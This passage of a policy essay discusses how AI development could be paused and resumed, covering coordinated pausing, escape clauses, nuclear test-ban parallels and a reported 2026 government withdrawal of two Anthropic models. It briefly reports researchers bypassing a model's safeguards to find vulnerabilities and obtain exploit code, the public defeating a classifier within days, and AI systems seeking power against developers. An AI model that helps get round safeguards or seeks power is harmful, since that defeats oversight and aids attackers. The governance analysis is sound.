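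A company's leaders can stop work on a model fastest because they control the computers, but they have the most to lose by stopping. Outside evaluators have less at stake but usually can't order a halt. Governments can, though their officials may know less about the model. Since a mistaken halt of a few weeks costs money and a mistaken restart could do far more harm, a sensible scheme would let any one of the three start a short halt but require wider agreement to end it.

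### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers in AI governance, worked out a response for several companies at once in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
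4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The notice to competitors makes this a fire alarm and more than a company policy, because each developer knows that the others have received the same warning. The notice must be specific enough for competitors to recognise related work, but if it also explains how the model acquired the capability, it could help a careless competitor reproduce that capability.

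If every company has to stop whenever one model fails, each company will also stop for more false alarms. The earlier example assumed a test that gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the quarters when no threshold is crossed. If five companies each use such a test and the errors are independent, all five will have to stop in 41 percent of those quarters (1 − 0.9⁵). If a second, independent test with the same false alarm rate has to confirm each failure, the figure falls to about 5 percent.

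Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it, which works only if the public learns that a model has failed. In a firmer version, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. In another, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. Sharing an auditor gives every company the same definition of failure, which the separate company policies lack. In the strictest version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities, so it also covers companies that would never have signed up.

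Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but single out antitrust law as an obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. When competitors agree to hold back a product, customers lose choices and may pay more, so courts are rightly suspicious of any reason the companies give.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Companies are fairly safe if each decides separately to pause, unless they discussed it first. A direct agreement between them carries the most risk. Hiring a common auditor does not remove that risk, because the companies have still agreed to stop together. A legal duty to pause mostly removes it, because each company is then obeying the state. A government that did not want to impose such a duty could exempt a narrow agreement that covers only the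 work a failed test concerns and ends once the precautions are ready.

### If-then commitments and escape clauses

Under a discretionary policy, a company or government chooses its response after the evidence arrives. An if-then commitment requires it to choose earlier, when no finished product is waiting for release. In Karnofsky's formulation, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. The delay ends once Y is in place, and there is no delay if the developer finishes Y before X appears.

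Some of the mitigations may take a long time. Karnofsky's examples include stopping users from getting a model to behave dangerously, making it hard to steal a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and having a strong plan to detect or counter a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes. In 2024 he saw no guarantee of solving the first problem on any particular schedule, and he thought it unclear how or when anyone could reliably detect or counter a power-seeking model. A company that makes its development conditional on these mitigations might have to stop for years, so it has a strong motive to look for a way out of the commitment.

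Anthropic's original promise to pause, which it dropped in February, shows how that can happen. Semafor describes the promise as a binary trigger and reports that a board member defended its replacement as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A company that can revise its commitment when it is tempted to continue has not bound itself in this way.

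Anthropic made the change because of its competitors, and OpenAI's framework has an escape clause for the same reason. Such clauses make a shared pause fragile. Suppose five companies promise to pause, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise. If the promises are unconditional, four or five companies will probably pause. If each promise lapses as soon as any competitor breaks its own, the pause lasts only if all five companies keep their promises, which has a probability of 59 percent (0.9⁵). Even a false rumour that one company had resumed work might end the pause.

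There is a real argument for the clauses, though, because without them four careful companies could stop work while the fifth overtook them, and some of the four might never have promised anything. A less damaging clause would require an outside body to confirm the competitor's breach, relax only the precautions that the breach had made pointless, and restore them when the competitor stopped. Companies could also agree that the promise takes effect only if competitors join, which would settle the matter before the alarm goes off.

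### How much time a threshold buys

Suppose a capability threshold gives a government twelve months, at the ordinary pace of progress, to respond before AI becomes dangerous. If progress runs four times as fast, the government has three months, and if it needs six months to decide, it will act three months too late.

The margin has to be at least s × t, where s is the speed of progress compared with the ordinary pace and t is the time from the crossing to a working halt. With fourfold speed and a six-month decision, the threshold must be at least 24 months of ordinary progress below the danger. This assumes a constant speed, so the margin must be larger if progress accelerates. If progress started at four times the ordinary pace and the speed doubled every six months, the original twelve-month margin would last about 2.6 months instead of three.

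Measurement also takes part of this time. METR's staff spent 78 days at Anthropic before publishing their assessment. If an evaluator started on the day the threshold was crossed and took equally long, everyone else would have about 13 days of the three months left.

Designers can set the threshold lower, which causes more false alarms and halts work earlier, or they can shorten t. An automatic trigger shortens t because work halts before anyone deliberates. For example, companies could agree to suspend certain work for 60 days once an evaluator certifies that the threshold has been crossed, while a government or an international body decides whether to continue the halt. Under the earlier assumptions, a single test gives one company a false alarm about every two and a half years, so mistaken 60-day halts would take up about 6 percent of its time. Requiring two independent tests to agree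 would cut that to about a tenth as much.

Automatic triggers can cause problems besides false alarms. A company that knows a test result will stop its work has more reason to delay the test or influence the result. A definition written years earlier may also fit the evidence badly, as Anthropic found with its research threshold. These problems matter less if the automatic stop is short and easy to reverse, such as suspending one model's use in research or postponing a large training run. People can then decide whether a longer stop is needed while the work is already paused.

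### Fire drills and hotlines

A written plan does not show how long a halt would take. In May 2026, Anthropic published a research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its arm for studying AI's effects on the world (Anthropic, 2026). The Institute asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. It wants people to act out the emergency in a tabletop exercise that really tests the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. It also asks where anyone could intervene to slow such an explosion, and whether governments or companies should have that ability.

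These are research questions, and the agenda doesn't include a design for a drill. A useful drill would start without warning, give participants incomplete and conflicting readings, and time each stage until engineers had stopped a harmless stand-in for a training run. This would test much more than a discussion among executives who already know the scenario. The drill should also include the restart, since participants may find that nobody has the authority to order it.

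The agenda also raises the question of what an AI crisis would need as its equivalent of the Cold War hotline between the American president and the Kremlin. It suggests that lines might run between companies, or between companies and states, as well as between states. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who heads the Institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that rival nations had found ways to talk about technologies that threatened humanity's existence, and would have to do so again. A hotline would be most useful for false alarms and suspected breaches. If one company's computers appear to be running during a halt, its competitors could ask for an explanation before restarting their own, though they would still need some way to check the answer.

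Axios notes that the agenda is also good marketing for a company whose brand depends on responsibility. But Anthropic would have had a use for such a drill within weeks.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

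On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A drill might have exposed this problem beforehand.

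### An export law used as a brake

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power over emerging technologies before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

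Both grounds were open to challenge. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that such letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular buyers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

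The order was much narrower than a pause in AI development, though Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested on the evening of the order that the long-discussed pause might have arrived. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The licence requirement governed who could have access to two existing models. Anthropic could still train a new one, and its American employees could still use Fable and Mythos for research. Albergotti's point about foreign staff was fair, since they do much of the work at frontier companies and a lasting order could have slowed development considerably. But export law is a poor basis for a halt on self-improvement, because a company can build a more capable model without exporting anything.

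### Speed without a threshold

The case also suggests that a government can stop access within days if one department has the power and is willing to use it. Commerce acted three days after the release. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order came so quickly that nobody outside government knew what had set it off. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It found in its own tests that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reports a different account from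 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Without an agreed trigger to check the model against, the two sides argued about motives. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the company had earlier refused the military certain uses of its models. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each method of bypassing safeguards by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a weapon and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could provide a trigger if governments and companies agreed on the score that requires a withdrawal.

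On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Commerce in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) which criteria would lead it to rescind the order and who would decide. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. By then Anthropic was working with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

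In exchange, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The new classifier addressed the original complaint, but the other conditions appeared only during the negotiations. The next company will have little more guidance. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its "voluntary" framework for new models in August without publishing it. Officials can follow an unpublished threshold, but it can't serve as a shared signal that it is time to act.

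### Criteria for ending a halt

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, considers when work could resume under an agreement among several states. His example is an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit the compute developers may use in training. He distinguishes relaxing the limit, which raises the permitted compute by a step, from ending the agreement. He surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer and found none with criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

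He judges each possible condition by four standards. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks a real fall in risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without making anything safer. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the parties have met it. The condition should also leave states enough sovereignty to withdraw if they change their minds, and preferably have a precedent in earlier treaties.

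| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
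| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Criteria that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. On that ranking, the best option appears to be progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. But nobody has yet defined how much progress is enough, so he recommends a combination.

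Finke finds his closest model in START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear forces. It ran for 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke's agreement would keep this structure but last five years, with a two-year extension if the parties agreed, and a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took roughly that long, so the signatories could still respond if an outsider began to build one.

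During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties would have to accept them. This part comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research and left binding limits to a protocol two years later. Finke would reverse the order for AI, putting the limits in force from the start and setting the conditions for relaxing them later.

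### Halts that end too easily, or never

A fixed term is the simplest way to end a halt, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year buying chips and planning large runs. Finke acknowledges that capabilities would keep growing under his compute limit, as they would under any fixed ceiling. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the permitted compute would be 7,776 (6⁵) times as effective after five years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that would take 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, far above the 10²⁶ in the American laws.

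Safety milestones depend on evidence rather than a set date, and the evidence can be misleading. Finke's example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a method for blocking harmful requests. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the private test had been the condition for resuming, companies would have restarted work with a safeguard that the public could defeat within a week. A milestone should therefore include public attempts to break the safeguard, and these should continue after work resumes.

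Other milestones could keep a halt in place after the danger has passed. If work can resume only after a period without AI-related incidents, anyone who wants the halt to continue can cause one. If resumption requires a joint global project that includes a particular state, that state can block it by staying out. A council of experts may be more or less cautious than the governments it advises. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would require broad scientific consensus and strong public support, and a safe technology could fail to win either.

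A vote can correct a badly chosen milestone, but the result depends heavily on the majority required. Suppose five parties each have an 80 percent chance of judging correctly whether it is safe to resume, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to resume | Chance of resuming when it is safe | Chance of resuming when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
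| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out a reckless restart, but it would prolong two out of three halts that should end. Repeated votes would make it more likely that a halt ends when it is safe to resume, but they would also give a dangerous proposal to resume more chances to pass. Real governments would not judge independently, since they would share much of the same evidence and vote according to their interests.

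The rule for a deadlock may matter more than the majority required. Under Finke's plan, the limit lapses after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, so a state that wants to resume can refuse to agree. If the limit continued by default, a state that benefited from the halt could block resumption by refusing to agree. One compromise would be to extend the halt for a short, fixed period after a deadlock and have an independent panel publish its reasons for or against resumption before each new vote.

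Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, makes each decision less drastic, because the parties can stop again if something goes wrong. Who should regain access first depends on the danger. In June, Commerce gave access first to Anthropic's foreign employees and selected partners, which made sense when the fear was misuse by outsiders. After an alarm for self-improvement, the company's own researchers should be among the last to regain use of the model for work on its successor, while customers could use it for ordinary tasks much sooner.

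## What nuclear test bans did and how far the comparison holds

Many proposals for an international halt on AI borrow from the bans on nuclear test explosions. Governments concluded three main test ban treaties between 1963 and 1996. The 1974 treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on AI training because it set a numerical limit of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT.

| Treaty | What it prohibits | How states check it | What followed |
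|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each state's own instruments | Testing moved underground |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Seismometers abroad and, from 1990, measurements at the test sites | Hundreds more tests, with disputes over their size |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A global monitoring network, plus inspections once the treaty is in force | Very few tests, but the treaty is still not in force |

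### The partial ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union would not accept the checks the other two considered necessary. In 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the places where they could detect explosions without entering one another's territory. They also agreed not to carry out underground explosions that would spread radioactive debris beyond their own borders.

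*30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, traces the treaty to protests over the effects of testing on health and the environment. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did not stop weapons development. A participant in later talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that underground testing continued intensively. A ban on releasing AI models could similarly leave development to continue in private.

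### How the limit became 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, when both wanted their Moscow summit to produce a success. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the most detailed account of what followed. One of the two writers worked for a consortium of seismologists and the other for an environmental group, and both favoured a complete test ban.

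The head of the American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150, because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the United States most likely chose 150 because that limit would interfere least with the American weapons programme.

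The limit took effect only in April 1976, to give the two governments time to finish a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Without that treaty, either side could have passed off a large weapons test as engineering. Until then, both were free to test above the 150-kiloton limit, and the United States tested prototypes at roughly two to seven times that yield. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data needed to certify the next generation of strategic weapons.

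Over the next 14 years, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The limit also mattered less over time, because more accurate missiles needed smaller warheads and designers got better at predicting large explosions from small ones.

### From ground motion to kilotons

An explosion of 150 kilotons is easy to detect from another continent, but its size is much harder to establish. Seismologists first calculated a magnitude, M, from the height of the P waves, the compression waves that usually arrive first. They then found the yield in kilotons, q, from the formula

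M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B came from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so the same explosion produces a larger signal there. The Americans had seen this effect in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test.

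Even with the right correction, the readings still contained random error. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of an explosion at the 150-kiloton limit would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Half the readings of such an explosion would exceed the limit, and a lawful test of 120 kilotons would appear to break it about 26 percent of the time.

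Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining measurements of different kinds of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. The chance of a false reading for the 120-kiloton test then falls to about 14 percent. More readings of the same kind do not remove the geological bias, because the bias shifts them all in the same direction.

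Calibration corrects bias by having each side announce the true yield of some explosions that the other has recorded. The treaty provided for this exchange only after ratification. Successive American administrations left the treaty unratified, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

### Disputed compliance

Once the limit took effect, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it preferred overestimating the size of Soviet tests to missing a violation.

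If the rock in Kazakhstan had the same effect as the rock at the Alaskan test, a lawful 80-kiloton explosion would still have appeared as about 155 kilotons (80 × √3.75) after half the correction was applied. The correction applies to magnitude, which is logarithmic, so half of it removes only the square root of the error in yield.

During the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and used the treaty to warn against signing agreements without ironclad verification. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to allow for geology. With the best estimate of the geological correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but all were within the scatter expected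 if every test had complied. This supports the Soviet case but does not prove that every test was lawful.

Those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating also overestimated how much measurement error would help a state cheat. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, and treated the whole range as room for cheating. But a state that exploded 300 kilotons had less than one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or below and an equal chance of one above 600, and it could not know beforehand which way the error would fall.

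Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether the limit was verifiable also opposed any stricter one. Their sympathies are a reason for caution, but a former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues welcomed long discussions of monitoring methods that were useless for a complete ban, because the delay made such a ban easier to resist.

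### Joint measurements and ratification

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and engineers calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismology would be nearly as good. CORRTEX also needed the testing country's help before the explosion, so it could not detect a secret test.

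In 1988 each country invited the other to measure an explosion at its own test site. In Nevada, the on-site CORRTEX method gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test, which appeared to violate the limit, while Soviet seismologists measured it from afar at 140. American officials insisted the test had been below the limit, and the discrepancy was well within CORRTEX's margin of error. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom combined two seismic estimates and got 113 kilotons (*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, 1989).

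The two governments agreed in June 1990 on new verification rules, which provided for measurements of this type at tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and inspections at those above 35. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after its signature and seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test. Inspections therefore came too late to settle the dispute over Soviet testing, though the United States continued testing until 1992.

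### The 1996 treaty in late 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, whether civilian or military. Negotiators failed to reach the consensus their conference required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In all, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. Even if each of the 44 had independently been 95 percent likely to ratify, the chance of all of them ratifying would have been about 10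 percent (0.95⁴⁴).

States have nevertheless mostly observed the ban. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing before 1996. But it made restraint a legal obligation, since signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose while they wait for it to enter into force. The treaty also created a monitoring network that is already operating. CTBTO, which runs the network, counts 307 certified facilities in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing treaty universalisation*. They detect vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive traces.

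The network is least reliable at detecting very small explosions. The nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, but the network can reliably detect a nuclear blast only above about 500 tons of explosive power, according to The Washington Times (2026). In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small test on 22 June 2020 in a large underground chamber to muffle the blast. China denies this. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The data cannot establish what caused them. An on-site inspection might have found the cause, but states can request one only once the treaty is in force.

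The accusation also matters under American law, because a 1992 statute prohibits underground American tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts" one (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A disputed test with a yield of a few tons could therefore be used to argue that the United States is no longer bound by its own ban, much as a rival's conduct can release an AI company from its safety promises.

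In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the tests under discussion were "noncritical explosions", which check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing by September 2026 but was probably still exploring its options. Two weeks later, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about preparing for tests a threat to the moratorium. The United States is also trying to get better at detecting tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment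 that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test.

### What a "test" of an AI system would be

A nuclear explosion is a single event, but an AI model passes through several stages that a treaty could define as a test. Release is the easiest stage to observe, but banning it would not stop a company from using the model internally beforehand. Evaluations, like nuclear tests, are meant to find out what a technology can do. Banning them would be counterproductive because companies would know less about the dangers of models they had already built.

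That leaves the training run. The draft treaty from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, because a developer could otherwise make an existing model much more capable. A developer can also pause a run and resume it in another data centre, so a treaty has to define where one run ends and the next begins.

A training run produces no signal like the one from a nuclear explosion. On the assumptions used earlier, 290 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days while drawing about 200 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 170 American homes. Larger data centres show up in satellite images and electricity records, but these don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. An AI treaty would need monitoring of chips and data centres from the first day, whereas the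 nuclear powers could rely on distant seismometers for decades.

### Whether the danger lies in the test

A well-contained underground nuclear test does little direct harm. The danger lies in the weapons, and a test ban addresses it indirectly by denying designers evidence that a new weapon will work. States that had already tested heavily kept their arsenals and learned to maintain them with simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. The ban thus preserves an American advantage. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, argues in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz* that America's adversaries would gain more than America from renewed testing, partly because they have tested less.

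An AI training run produces the dangerous model itself, which the developer can copy and use as soon as the run ends. A limit on training is therefore closer to a ban on producing weapons than to a ban on testing them, and could be more effective if states obeyed it. Nuclear designers could extrapolate from small explosions and deploy a large warhead without testing it at full size. AI developers also extrapolate from small training runs, but they must complete the large run before anyone can use the model. Better algorithms weaken this advantage of a training limit over time.

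A limit on training would also leave existing models in place, so the leading companies would stay ahead. States that are behind have the same reason to object as states that had conducted few nuclear tests, and may demand access to those models in return for agreeing.

### Actors and civilian losses

The 1974 treaty had two parties, and governments owned every bomb. In contrast, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built only two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A state that signs an AI treaty therefore has to control private firms with strong commercial reasons to keep developing AI. Still, only a few states may matter at first, since the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the computing power for AI, according to the same article.

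The comparison is weakest on the loss of civilian uses. The United States gave up peaceful nuclear explosions in 1973, and the Soviet programme, which had carried out over 100 of them, ended in 1988 amid environmental objections. Few people missed these explosions, but an AI system that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone make a nerve agent, so a limit on capability gives up both uses. MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of an executive council agreed. Each exception gives developers a reason to describe a general model as a medical one. The companion treaty of 1976 solved a similar problem for nuclear explosions by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to those used for engineering.

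### Rival precedents

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires its other members to renounce them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. The comparison with AI holds in one important way, because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and advanced AI needs advanced chips, all of which are scarce. But power stations can run without bomb-grade fuel, whereas the same chips can run both harmless and dangerous models. A finished model is also far easier to smuggle than a reactor. The treaty is therefore a useful precedent for controlling chips, but it offers little help once a model has leaked.

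The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows a huge civilian chemical industry to operate. Inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and the rules are stricter for more dangerous substances. The convention is a better guide than a test ban for regulating companies that do mostly useful work. However, it defines a chemical weapon largely by its intended purpose, and a similar definition for AI would not cover a developer that meant no harm but lost control of its model.

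**Ozone.** Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments cut the production of ozone-destroying chemicals in stages, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and helped poorer countries pay for the change. They can tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. A compute limit that has to fall as algorithms improve would need a similar procedure. The comparison is limited because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals and customers lost little, whereas a company that wants the most capable AI has no harmless substitute to buy.

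Klyman and Piliero doubt that any nuclear-style regime can contain AI and would mostly regulate conduct instead. One of their models is the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves. They suggest states could adapt its advance warnings to announce large training runs. Another model is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space. They also cite the 2015 pledge by China and the United States not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, though American officials later accused China of breaking it.

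Rules of conduct are easier to agree on than numerical limits and do not become outdated as fast. They work for harms that a government chooses to commit, such as influence operations. They do less about recursive self-improvement, because the danger comes from building the system, even if its owner intends to use it responsibly. For that risk, some limit on development is hard to avoid, and the nuclear treaties remain a useful record of what goes wrong with such limits.

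### Lessons that survive the differences

Negotiators should set the limit according to the danger before they ask what each side's programme can tolerate. Otherwise a recommended limit of 75 kilotons can become 150 within days. The limit, or at least a freeze on larger training runs, should also apply from signature. The nuclear limit took effect almost two years after signature, which gave weapon designers enough time to collect the data they needed for a generation of missiles. At the present speed of AI research, even a few months' delay could make the limit pointless.

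Governments should calibrate their measurements before making the first accusation. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a statistical range comparable to the precision claimed for CORRTEX, but the estimate varied even more with the assumptions behind it. More measurements of the same kind would not remove that error, just as more seismic readings could not remove the error caused by the rock under Kazakhstan. Governments could calibrate by testing the same few models, comparing their results and agreeing on corrections.

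Negotiators of an AI treaty should also decide how to treat small overruns. In 1974 and 1976, American and Soviet negotiators discussed bombs that turned out slightly stronger than predicted, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but would justify consultations. A training run is easier to plan than an explosion, so an AI treaty could allow less leeway, but capability measurements will need some. The people who take those measurements should not work for an agency that wants the limit to fail.

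A treaty can be useful before it takes legal effect. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the 150-kiloton limit for 14 years without ratifying the treaty that set it, and the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty operates even though that treaty has not entered into force. In both cases, the serious gap has been the lack of power to inspect. An AI agreement would need that power from the start because AI has no equivalent of the seismometers that detect nuclear tests from a distance.

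## Drafting the treaty

Four proposals for a treaty on AI development differ on what states would give up, where the limit is set, who may change it and who is exempt.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is a short legal text from 2023. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a longer agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the provisions of a conditional treaty, first proposed in 2024, under which evaluations of a model can trigger a pause.

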